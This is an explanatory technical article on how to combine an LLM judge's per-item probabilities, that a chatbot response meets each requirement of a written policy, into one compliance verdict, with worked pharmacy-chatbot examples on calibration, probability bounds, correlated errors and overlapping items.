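# Combining item-by-item compliance probabilities into one verdict on whether a response follows a policy

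## From a written policy to a list of item probabilities

Companies that run public chatbots usually write down what the chatbot may and may not say. A busy chatbot produces far more responses than staff can check against these rules, so a second language model often does the checking. That model could read all the rules and give a single judgment. A common alternative is to split the rules into short yes/no questions, have the model give a probability for each, and combine the probabilities into one figure for the response.

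The *policy* is the set of written rules that a response must follow. An *item* is a yes/no question that checks one requirement of the policy, worded so that yes means the response satisfies it. The *judge* is the language model that answers the items. The *item probability* p_i is the probability the judge gives that the response satisfies item i, and the *violation probability* is 1 − p_i. An *aggregation rule* is a function that combines the item probabilities into one overall figure. The *verdict*, compliant or not, comes from comparing that figure with a threshold.

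Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot. A customer writes that she takes tablets for high blood pressure and asks whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot suggests a dose, mentions that ibuprofen can interfere with blood-pressure medicine, and ends by remarking that she could always ask someone if she is worried. The pharmacy's policy yields five items, and the judge gives these probabilities:

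| Item | Question | p_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the reply avoid posing as a human pharmacist? | 0.99 |
| 2 | Does the reply avoid telling the customer to stop or change a prescribed medicine? | 0.97 |
| 3 | Is every dose in the reply within the limit printed on the packet? | 0.95 |
| 4 | Does the reply warn of any known interaction with a medicine the customer has named? | 0.90 |
| 5 | Does the reply tell the customer to check with a pharmacist or doctor before taking the new medicine? | 0.80 |

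Item 5 is in doubt because "ask someone" may or may not count as sending her to a pharmacist. The aggregation rules in use will give this reply very different scores.

### Writing the items

Developers usually split a policy into items because language models judge narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI broke a policy on refusing unsafe requests into binary statements, such as whether a response contains an apology. The researchers observed that models classified single statements more accurately than they rated responses against a large policy. Even with these narrow questions, the smallest of four judge models averaged only about 44% accuracy on 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, while the largest averaged about 94%. The researchers had also tuned their prompts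 on those responses, so even the higher figure may be slightly too high.

People can write the items, or a model can draft them. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used a language model to turn an airline's customer-service policy into a checklist for each action that changes a booking, with items such as whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer explicitly confirmed. Of 43 requirements in the policy, 29 depended on the earlier dialogue or on what the agent had already looked up. No judge can assess these items from the last message alone. Item 4 in the pharmacy example also makes no sense without the customer's message.

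In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) list five properties of a well-formed item: it measures a single behaviour, its conditions do not contradict each other, the judge can settle it from the material supplied, the conditions for a high or a low score are concrete, and it is clear when the item applies. The first property matters most for combining the probabilities later. If the pharmacy merged items 3 and 4 into "gives a safe dose and warns of interactions", the judge would have to combine two probabilities itself, by a rule nobody chose, before the official aggregation rule was applied.

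Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, similarly filtered items when they built a test set for judges. They removed items that bundled independent conditions, asked for a subjective preference or relied on missing information. A demand for the "most up-to-date" information, for instance, has no fixed answer unless someone specifies a date or a source. Even after the filtering, two independent groups of human annotators agreed on only 90.4% of the yes/no labels, and the researchers had to settle the rest by going back to the evidence. The labels used to score a judge are therefore somewhat uncertain themselves.

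### Getting a probability out of the judge

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt demands a bare yes or no, one can read the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to add up to one:

p_i = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.72 to yes and 0.08 to no, with the rest spread over other tokens, the item probability is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Mu and colleagues obtained their probabilities from the yes and no tokens. The method requires only one short answer per item, but it needs access to token probabilities, which commercial APIs may not provide. The probabilities also tend to be extreme when the judge writes out its reasoning before answering. *VERDI* (2026) describes judges whose token probability stays near 1.0 on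 wrong verdicts, even when their written reasoning contradicts the verdict.

Another method is to ask the model for a percentage. Any model can give one, but the numbers are coarse. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, asked Llama3-70B for a score between 0 and 1, and it mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five. A judge that answers this way would rarely produce the 0.97 and 0.99 in the pharmacy table. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) partly avoids this problem with a hybrid method. It has the model begin its confidence with "0.", reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits, and uses those probabilities to average over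 the digits.

The remaining method is to ask the judge about an item several times and use the share of yes answers as the probability. The repetition can use sampling, where the model picks its tokens with some randomness, or different wordings of the question. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six paraphrases of the judging prompt and no randomness. Six answers allow only seven possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6, and the pharmacy's five items would need thirty calls. More seriously, the share measures only how stable the judge's answer is, so if the judge misreads item 5 the same way every time, the share will be 0 or 1 despite the error.

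The most trustworthy method of getting probabilities from a judge seems to depend on the model and the task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that probabilities the judge stated on request missed the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average, against 0.27 for token probabilities. However, that judge was choosing the better of two responses, not answering yes/no items. By contrast, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that when models are trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward), their stated confidence is unreliable, and usually less reliable than their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that one model can do well on token probabilities and badly on stated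 confidence, or the reverse. The judge therefore has to be measured again whenever the method changes.

Many prompts ask how confident the judge is in its answer, whether that answer is yes or no. "No, 90% sure" then means an item probability of 0.10, not 0.90.

### What it means for the numbers to be calibrated

A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that responses satisfy about 90% of the items to which it gives 0.9. A single answer can't show whether a judge is calibrated. If the judge gives 0.80 to item 5 in the pharmacy reply, we can check only whether the reply sends the customer to a pharmacist, not whether 0.80 was the right probability. To test that, we have to collect many answers near 0.80 and count how many of those items were satisfied.

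Take an invented judge that has answered 1,000 items, all of which people have also labelled:

| Predicted probability | Number of answers | Observed share satisfied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

This judge's predicted probability is higher than the observed share in every row. On a reliability diagram, which plots the observed share against the predicted probability, all four points would lie below the diagonal.

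*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. It sorts the answers into bins of similar probability, takes the absolute gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |o_m − c_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, o_m is the observed share satisfied and c_m is the average predicted probability. For the invented judge this gives 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.059, so its probabilities are off by about six percentage points on average. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't show the direction of the error, and a judge that is too pessimistic could also have an ECE of 0.059.

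Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the result depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. They also note that a predictor can push its ECE towards zero by always giving the overall average. In the table, responses satisfied 827 of the 1,000 items. A judge that gave every item 0.827 would have an ECE of exactly zero but couldn't tell a good response from a bad one.

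The *Brier score* exposes this trick because it penalizes vague probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for satisfied, 0 for violated), so lower is better. The constant judge scores 0.143 and the over-optimistic judge scores 0.130, so the over-optimistic judge is more informative despite its worse calibration.

### Items that do not apply

A policy has to cover many situations, so only part of it applies to a single response. On one dataset, Roy and colleagues found that about 11.5 of their 20 reusable criteria applied to a typical prompt. If the pharmacy's customer had asked about opening hours, items 3, 4 and 5 would not have applied.

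If a judge must answer yes or no on an item that doesn't apply, it still produces a probability, but a misleading one. Li and colleagues found this when scoring responses on a pool of 100 safety rules. When a rule was irrelevant to the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection in a conversation about cybercrime, the probabilities of yes and no fluctuated because neither answer was right. They added a third option, "Irrelevant", which drew probability away from both, and scored each rule by P(yes) − P(no).

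That score suited Li and colleagues, who were comparing two responses under the same rule, but it is not a probability of compliance. If the judge puts 0.04 on yes, 0.02 on no and 0.94 on irrelevant, rescaling yes and no alone to sum to 1 gives 0.67 for yes, which looks like serious doubt about a response that has done nothing wrong. The difference between yes and no is 0.02, close to the zero that a relevant item would get if the judge were evenly split between them. Shifting the difference onto a scale from 0 to 1, which Li and colleagues mention as an option for their own comparisons, would give 0.51.

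A verdict on compliance needs the probability that the response does not violate the item, either because it satisfies the item or because the item does not apply. With three options, this probability is P(yes) + P(irrelevant), or 1 − P(no), which is 0.98 in the example. This convention misses a violation when the judge wrongly labels the violated item irrelevant.

Judges also need enough context to recognise which items do not apply. Kang and colleagues compared a verifier that saw only the generated checklist with one that also saw the original policy text. The verifier with the policy text blocked 44.1% of attempted booking changes, down from 60.1% with the checklist alone, and still caught all the violations. They credit the policy text with helping the verifier mark items as not applicable. That is plausible, but the checklist-only verifier also had to block whenever any item failed,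 while the other treated the checklist as advice, so some of the drop may come from the looser instruction.

An item can apply to a response even when there isn't enough evidence to judge it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the judge a separate "cannot assess" answer and lets the user decide whether to skip such an item, give it zero or partial credit, or fail it. The choice matters a lot for a strict policy, because if the item is skipped, a response can pass without evidence that it met that requirement.

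### Three things the overall figure could mean

The output of an aggregation rule might estimate the *overall compliance probability*, the probability that the response satisfies every item that applies to it. Written policies normally require a response to satisfy all of these items. The instructions in *AdaGuard* (2026), a system that checks inputs and responses against policies, allow a verdict of compliance only if the text complies with every part of the policy.

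The figure might instead be the expected share of items satisfied. If every reply breaks one rule in ten, the average share is 90%, but no reply is compliant. Rao and Callison-Burch scored a model's responses to 81 prompts, each with about seven items, by the weighted share of items met. The average was 0.756, but only 21 of the 81 responses (26%) met every item. After further training, the average rose about 5%, to 0.795, while the number of responses that met every item rose about 43%, to 30.

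The third candidate is a person's overall judgment of the response. Pan and colleagues give an illustrative case in which an anxious user asks for help with a job interview. One response is warm and practical, and the other is correct but curt. People prefer the warm one, but the judge credits it with 3 of 5 items and the curt one with 4 of 5. This is partly because the judge wrongly credited the curt response with an empathetic tone. But even correct item answers would not guarantee agreement, because people weigh requirements unequally and react to things no item mentions. When Roy and colleagues gave judges a set of general criteria distilled from human preferences, the judges picked the response people preferred in 65.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 68.6% after the researchers selected the criteria that best tracked those preferences.

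Roy and colleagues exclude from their method any rules that ought to override preferences, such as safety floors and hard policy constraints. The pharmacy's rules are of this kind. A customer may well like a friendly reply that never sends her to a pharmacist, and if the pharmacy tunes its aggregation rule on customer ratings, the rule will then score such replies higher.

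## What item probabilities leave open about the whole

The judge's five item probabilities for the pharmacy reply do not determine the probability that the reply satisfies all five items. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of the facts, each consistent with what the judge has seen. The reply violates item 1 in 1 version, item 2 in 3, item 3 in 5, item 4 in 10 and item 5 in 20. The item probabilities determine these counts, but not how often violations of different items occur in the same version.

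If no version contains more than one violation, 20 + 10 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 39 versions are non-compliant, and the reply complies in the other 61. If every version that violates one of items 1 to 4 also violates item 5, only 20 versions are non-compliant, and the reply complies in 80. The overall compliance probability can be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.80.

### The bounds for any number of items

For n items the same reasoning gives the Boole-Fréchet bounds, after the mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet:

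max(0, 1 − Σ (1 − p_i)) ≤ P(all items satisfied) ≤ min p_i

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a short proof of the bounds for a chain of problem-solving steps that succeeds only if every step does, and the same proof applies to items. A response that satisfies every item also satisfies the least probable one, so the overall probability cannot exceed the smallest p_i. The lower bound holds because the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the violation probabilities, which counts a case with two violations twice. The two overlap patterns in the pharmacy example reach the two ends of the range, so tighter bounds would require further information.

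Two common aggregation rules each give one point in this range. The minimum is the upper end, 0.80, and the product, which is correct if the items are independent, is 0.66. Whether the choice matters depends on the threshold. Wherever the true probability lies in the range, the pharmacy reply passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.9. At 0.7, the verdict depends on how the violations overlap.

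The lower bound weakens quickly as a policy gains items. It can also be written as Σ p_i − (n − 1), which is above zero only if the mean item probability is above 1 − 1/n. That cut-off is 0.80 for five items, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. If a judge gives 0.95 to each of twenty items, the bounds allow any overall probability from 0 to 0.95. Even items that do not apply can lower the bound. The irrelevant item in the earlier three-option example had a violation probability of 0.02, so fifteen items like it would lower the bound by 0.30.

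The true figure can also be zero in practice. Suppose another reply tells the customer to "take two of those every four hours". If "those" are the ibuprofen tablets, the dose is over the packet limit and the reply violates item 3. If they are the blood-pressure tablets, the reply changes a prescribed medicine and violates item 2. A judge that rates the two readings equally likely should give each item a compliance probability of 0.50, even though the reply breaks the policy either way.

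### Covariance and shared causes

For two items, a single extra number closes the gap. Let X_i be 1 if the response satisfies item i and 0 if it does not. The average of X_i is p_i, and the average of the product X_1X_2 is the probability that the response satisfies both items. The *covariance* of X_1 and X_2 is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

P(both) = p_1 p_2 + Cov(X_1, X_2)

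For items 4 and 5 in the pharmacy example, p_4 p_5 is 0.72 and the probability of complying with both is between 0.70 and 0.80, so the covariance must lie between −0.02 and 0.08. The covariance is zero if the items are independent and positive if violating one makes violating the other more likely. In the "two of those" reply it is −0.25, because each violation rules out the other.

With three items, the covariances between pairs are no longer enough:

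P(all three) = p_1 p_2 p_3 + p_1 Cov(X_2, X_3) + Cov(X_1, X_2X_3)

The last term depends on how often the response satisfies all three items, which the pairwise probabilities don't determine. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) extends this formula to any number of components.

A shared cause can make the covariance terms large. Suppose a customer refers to a medicine by an ambiguous abbreviation, and the chatbot's reply has to satisfy ten items about that medicine. The judge gives each item 0.95. With probability 0.04 the chatbot has misread the abbreviation, so that the whole reply concerns the wrong drug and violates all ten items. If it has read the abbreviation correctly, the reply satisfies each item with probability 0.95 / 0.96 ≈ 0.990, independently of the others. The overall compliance probability is then

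0.96 × (0.95 / 0.96)^10 ≈ 0.86

If the ten items were independent, the probability that the reply complies with all of them would be 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. The expected number of violations is 0.5 per reply either way. Under independence, the violations are spread out, and the chance of at least one is 40%. With the shared misreading, four fifths of the expected violations come from the 4% of cases where the chatbot has the wrong drug and violates all ten items, and the chance of any violation falls to 14%. A threshold of 0.8 would pass the reply with the shared misreading and fail it under independence, although the judge's ten numbers are identical.

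### Correlation across responses and linked doubts about one response

"The items are correlated" can describe a collection of responses or the uncertainty about one of them. Across a collection, some replies are careful and satisfy most rules, while others are careless and break several. For a single reply, the text and the customer's message are fixed, so the only uncertainty is about what the judge could not settle from them, such as what "ask someone" means or which drug an abbreviation refers to. A verdict on that reply requires the probability that it satisfies every item given what the judge has seen, so multiplying the item probabilities is correct if these remaining doubts are independent.

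If the item probabilities are correct for each response, the covariance across the collection splits into two parts:

Cov(X_1, X_2) = average of Cov(X_1, X_2 given the response) + Cov(p_1, p_2)

The term Cov(p_1, p_2) is positive when responses that are likely to comply with one item also tend to be likely to comply with the other. The average of the covariances given the response measures how correlated the two items remain once the response is known. Only this remaining correlation makes the product p_1 p_2 wrong as the probability that a single response complies with both items.

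Suppose half of the pharmacy's replies are careful and get 1.00 on both items 4 and 5, while the careless half get 0.60 on both, and the doubts about the two items are independent within each reply. Overall, 80% of replies satisfy each item and 68% satisfy both, more than the 64% expected if compliance with the two items were uncorrelated across replies. Multiplying the two probabilities is still correct for each reply. It gives 1.00 for the careful replies and 0.36 for the careless ones, which average to 0.68. Multiplying the average pass rates, 0.80 × 0.80, would be a mistake. But if a reply gets 0.80 on both items because both depend on the same unclear word, the probability that it satisfies both is 0.80, and multiplying wrongly gives 0.64.

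The judge also affects how strongly the doubts are linked. A judge that could not tell careful replies from careless ones might give both items 0.80 every time. Each item's probabilities would be calibrated, but carelessness would be a hidden shared cause of failures, so the product would be 0.64 even though 68% of the replies satisfy both items.

With human labels for both items on the same responses, a team can estimate how strongly the doubts about the two items are linked. For each response, it subtracts the item probability from the outcome (1 for compliance, 0 for a violation) on each item, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over many responses. With p_4 = 0.90 and p_5 = 0.80, a reply that violates both items contributes (−0.90) × (−0.80) = 0.72, and one that violates only item 5 contributes 0.10 × (−0.80) = −0.08. If the item probabilities are correct and the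 doubts are independent, the average is zero. A positive average suggests that the doubts are linked, but it can also come from a judge whose probabilities are too high on both items, so the team should calibrate each item first.

### Errors shared between judges

Much of the evidence on linked errors concerns different judges that fail on the same item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers, twelve from each of seven datasets, three language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, against 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second classifier of the same type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

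Panels of judges show the same problem. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average pairwise error correlation of 0.39, so together they provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one in total. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten unanimous judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

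Peng and colleagues found less overlap, with their three leading judges sharing on average 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding work. That may still be more than chance would produce. If the figures count errors made by both judges as a share of errors made by either, two independent judges that are each wrong on a tenth of items would share about 5%. The studies also measured different things, since Rao and Callison-Burch's 96.0% covers only confident mistakes.

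A second judge adds less when it shares errors with the first. If several models misread an abbreviation in the same way, averaging their answers will not expose the mistake. But we can't tell from these results whether a judge that is wrong about item 4 is also likely to be wrong about item 5, and the overall compliance probability depends on that.

### Errors shared between items

There is less evidence on how one judge's errors are related across items. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge was wrong on 4.72% of items, nearly always because it accepted a claim that the answer did not contain. Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient that rises when satisfied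 items concentrate in the same responses. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, but averaged 0.470 in simulations that added independent errors to the correct verdicts at the same rates. Only 1.7% of the simulations gave a value at least as high as the judge's. The judge's errors therefore seem to cluster within questions and responses.

These results come from one judge on 13 questions. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so some of the clustering of errors may come from a few badly worded lines rather than from misread answers. Zhu also shows that a team cannot detect linked errors from the judge's verdicts alone. Satisfied items already clustered in the better answers, so the correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.523, almost the same as the judge's.

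*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses a larger sample, in which twelve models graded 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. The average raw correlation between a model's five grades ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across models, but much of that reflects good essays being good in several ways. After statistical adjustment for essay quality and grader severity, the correlation averaged 0.26. Educational researchers call this remaining correlation *halo* and attribute it to a general impression that influences the separate grades. When six of the cheaper models graded each competency in a separate call, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

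That drop is more informative than the level, which depends heavily on the statistical model. The same human graders had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calculation and 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Zhu's data are yes/no verdicts and Sunkavalli's are grades, so neither study measures the covariance that remains once a judge has stated its probabilities, though both suggest that it is often positive.

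### Asking several items in one call

A developer can ask a model about all the items in one prompt or about each item in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of items, but its verdicts matched on every item in only 36% of conversations. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

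The 36% of conversations that kept every verdict is about what independent changes would produce, so it isn't evidence that the changes cluster. If each verdict changed independently with probability 0.113, about 30% of conversations with ten items, the most the experiment allowed, would keep every verdict, and the share would be higher for shorter checklists. The result does show that an item probability can depend on which other items are in the prompt.

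Judging several items in one call can also reduce accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested six judges on items one at a time and in groups. On records of coding agents at work, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every judge became less accurate once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten percentage points. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens, the changes were small, with some increases and some decreases. They did not test whether the errors fell on the same responses.

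Rao and Callison-Burch found no general loss of accuracy on shorter texts. Of 27 comparisons between whole checklists and single items, 16 had accuracies within five points of each other, seven were inconclusive, and four showed clear differences, two gains and two losses. The choice of method still affected some verdicts. On a repeated subset, agreement between the two methods was 3.5 to 10.3 points lower than agreement between two runs of the whole checklist. They did not test whether questions in one request influence one another when a classifier such as Jev answers them.

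Separate calls seem safer for long material and for items that invite a general impression, but they can't remove doubt that comes from the response itself. If the customer's abbreviation is ambiguous, for example, it remains ambiguous in all ten calls.

### Narrowing the range with pairwise measurements

A team that knows the probability that a response satisfies each pair of items can tighten the Boole-Fréchet bounds without assuming independence. In the pharmacy example, items 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. On their own, these allow any probability from 0.65 to 0.80 for satisfying all three. Suppose the reply satisfies both items 3 and 4 with probability 0.88, both 3 and 5 with 0.79, and both 4 and 5 with 0.77. The probability of satisfying all three cannot exceed the 0.77 for items 4 and 5. The reply satisfies item 5 but violates item 3 with probability 0.01, and satisfies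 item 5 but violates item 4 with probability 0.03. Subtracting both from 0.80 gives a lower bound of 0.76, so the width of the range falls from 0.15 to 0.01.

For more items, a computer can do this with a *linear program*, a method that finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity under linear constraints. With n items there are 2^n patterns of satisfied and violated items. Each pattern gets an unknown probability, and these probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The probabilities of the patterns that satisfy item i must add up to p_i, and those of the patterns that satisfy both i and j must add up to the joint probability for that pair. The program finds the lowest and highest possible probability for the pattern with no violations. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no method can give a narrower range from the same information.

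Their data concern AI agents that carry out retail and financial tasks, not checklist items. On 717 tasks that four agents all attempted, the success rates for single agents and pairs implied that all four succeeded on a share between 0.508 and 0.557. The observed share was 0.533. Adding the rates for groups of three narrowed the range to 0.527–0.534. These ranges assume the measured rates are exact. When the researchers allowed for sampling error, the guaranteed minimum fell to 0.246 with pairs and 0.412 with groups of three.

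For a verdict on one response, the pairwise figures must describe uncertainty about that response. Success rates counted over many responses also include correlation between items that arises because some responses are better overall than others. A developer could ask the judge directly whether the response satisfies both items in each pair, but this takes 10 extra questions for five items and 45 for ten, and the judge may answer inconsistently. The program also grows quickly, from 32 patterns for five items to about a million for twenty.

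Bhardwaj and colleagues object to fitting a model of the dependence that returns a single figure, because very different situations can produce the same success rates for individual components and pairs. In their example, three components each succeed with probability 0.60, and each pair succeeds together with probability 0.465. One standard model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, assumes that a single hidden, normally distributed factor links all the components. It gives a probability of 0.392 that all three succeed, but another distribution with the same individual and pairwise rates gives 0.330.

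They then simulated data from that other distribution and used the fitted copula to compute a lower limit that should have been at or below the truth 95% of the time. It was at or below the truth in 36% of runs with 250 observations and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the limit more precise around the wrong value. The limit from the linear program was at or below the truth in every run. When the data did come from the copula model, the copula limit was at or below the truth in 94% to 96% of runs. The other distribution was the worst case that the pairwise rates allowed, so the simulation shows that the failure can happen unnoticed, but not that it is common.

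If a team's annotators have labelled every item on the same responses, the team can find out how often responses follow the whole policy by counting, without using either method.

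## Multiplying the item probabilities

The *product rule* multiplies the item probabilities of a response to get its overall compliance probability:

P(all items satisfied) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

For the pharmacy reply this is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.657.

The rule comes from the *chain rule* of probability, which holds for any set of items:

P(all items satisfied) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(n given 1 to n − 1)

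Here P(2 given 1) is the probability that the response satisfies item 2 if it satisfies item 1. Each later factor is likewise conditional on the response satisfying all the items before it. If the items are independent, knowing that the response satisfies the earlier items does not change the probability that it satisfies the next one, so each factor is p_i and the chain rule becomes the product rule.

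In an exercise in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), two sensors detect an object with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, and both detect it with probability 0.5. Multiplying the individual probabilities gives only 0.42. Once the first sensor has detected the object, the second detects it with probability 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83 rather than 0.7, for instance because they cover overlapping areas. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) similarly notes that a reasoning stage's success rate after correct earlier stages can differ from its success rate on its own.

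The product has no weights, so it makes every item a *veto item*, one whose violation alone makes the response non-compliant. If the judge gave item 3 a probability of 0.02, the product would be at most 0.02, however well the response did on the other items. This suits a policy in which every item is compulsory, but it can't correct for a judge that is certain and wrong. If the judge wrongly answers no every time it is asked about one item, that item's share of yes answers is 0, and so is the product.

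Small doubts matter much less than large ones. Item 5, at 0.80, lowers the product about as much as 22 items at 0.99 would.

### Long policies and low products

Even small doubts add up as a policy gains items:

| Number of items | Product if every item is at 0.95 | Product if every item is at 0.99 | Probability each item needs for a product of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.979 |
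| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.995 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a reply that gets 0.95 on everything passes a ten-item policy and fails a twenty-item one.

Aksu recommends adding the failure probabilities to get a first estimate of how often a chain of steps fails. For the pharmacy reply, the sum is 0.39, close to the product rule's 0.343. For twenty items, each with a 0.95 probability of compliance, the sum is 1.00 but the product rule gives 0.64, so the shortcut works only when the sum is small.

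A longer policy is harder to follow, so some of the fall in the product is correct. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the final response has to meet several requirements, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope. Models satisfied between 84% and 93% of the individual items, whether a task had few items or many. But the share of responses that satisfied every item fell from 75.7% on tasks with one to three items to 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20.

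The product also falls when the judge's doubt has nothing to do with the response. If a judge never assigns an item a probability above 0.95, even in clear cases, a flawless reply scores at most 0.36 under a twenty-item policy. Items that do not apply also lower the product. Fifteen of them at 0.98 each multiply to 0.74. A team can avoid this by leaving out items that plainly do not apply before multiplying, at the risk of leaving out one that does.

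### Items that overlap

Suppose the pharmacy adds a sixth item: "Does the reply refer the customer to a health professional?" The answer again depends on whether "ask someone" counts, so the judge gives 0.80 again. The product drops from 0.657 to 0.525 because the product rule counts the same doubt twice, although the reply is as likely to comply as before.

The same thing happens when a general item contains a specific one. Suppose the policy also asks whether all the dosing advice in a reply is correct, and the judge gives 0.93. A reply that satisfies this item must also satisfy item 3, which concerns the dose limit on the packet. The probability of satisfying both is therefore 0.93, but the product is 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.88.

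Items often overlap when language models draft them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system that has a model write criteria from several roles and then removes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria because a model that merged them might add its own bias, and because agreement between roles can indicate that a criterion is important. The second reason makes sense for a weighted score, where repeating a criterion gives it more influence. It doesn't apply to a product of probabilities, where failing any one requirement is already enough to fail the response and repeating a requirement only counts the same doubt again.

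In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare overlapping criteria to two blood tests that both indicate inflammation, which a doctor should not count as independent evidence. They had a model discard criteria that substantially overlapped with existing ones, then adjusted the weights of the remaining criteria for correlation. A team that multiplies item probabilities can use the same filter, but the weights are designed for a sum rather than a product.

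*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) has guidelines that a policy team could use to decide whether one criterion covers another. A general criterion can cover a specific one if, in ordinary scoring, the same event would affect the score on both. A criterion that rewards doing X and one that penalises failing to do X also cover each other.

Items can overlap without resembling each other. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to twelve constraints per response and checked them with programs. For most pairs of constraints, failing one was only weakly related to failing the other, and the average correlation was 0.067. But the correlation was about 0.50 between a required number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. A response with the wrong number of sentences fails both.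 When judging one response, such a pair causes double counting only if the judge is unsure about the shared feature, here the number of sentences.

Asking conditional questions, as the chain rule requires, fixes this. For the sixth pharmacy item, the judge would get: "Suppose the reply does tell the customer to check with a pharmacist or doctor. Does it refer her to a health professional?" The answer should be close to 1.00, which leaves the product at 0.657. For the general dosing item, the judge would assume that every dose is within the packet limit and say whether the rest of the dosing advice is correct. A consistent judge would answer 0.93 / 0.95 ≈ 0.98, and 0.95 × 0.98 gives back 0.93.

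Conditional questions also work when one violation rules out another. In the "take two of those" reply, the plain product is 0.25, but the true probability is 0. If the judge assumes that the dose is within the limit, "those" must be the blood-pressure tablets, so the reply changes a prescribed medicine. The conditional probability of compliance is therefore 0, which makes the product 0.

Only items that seem to overlap need conditional probabilities. A judge may handle these hypothetical questions badly, so a team can test it by asking in both orders. P(1) × P(2 given 1) should equal P(2) × P(1 given 2), and if the two products differ much, the judge's answers are inconsistent.

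Some items make sense only if another one holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit for using evidence, which a response should not fully earn if its facts are wrong. Their method discounts the dependent criterion's score more when its prerequisite is more likely to fail. With a strong dependency and a prerequisite score of 0.5, it multiplies the dependent score by 0.6. It then takes a weighted sum of the discounted scores. Multiplying the discounted scores together would wrongly count the prerequisite's failure twice, once in its own score and again in the discount. In their model no discount applies when every prerequisite holds, so the probability that all the criteria hold is the product of the original scores.

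### Predicting how often a model follows every instruction

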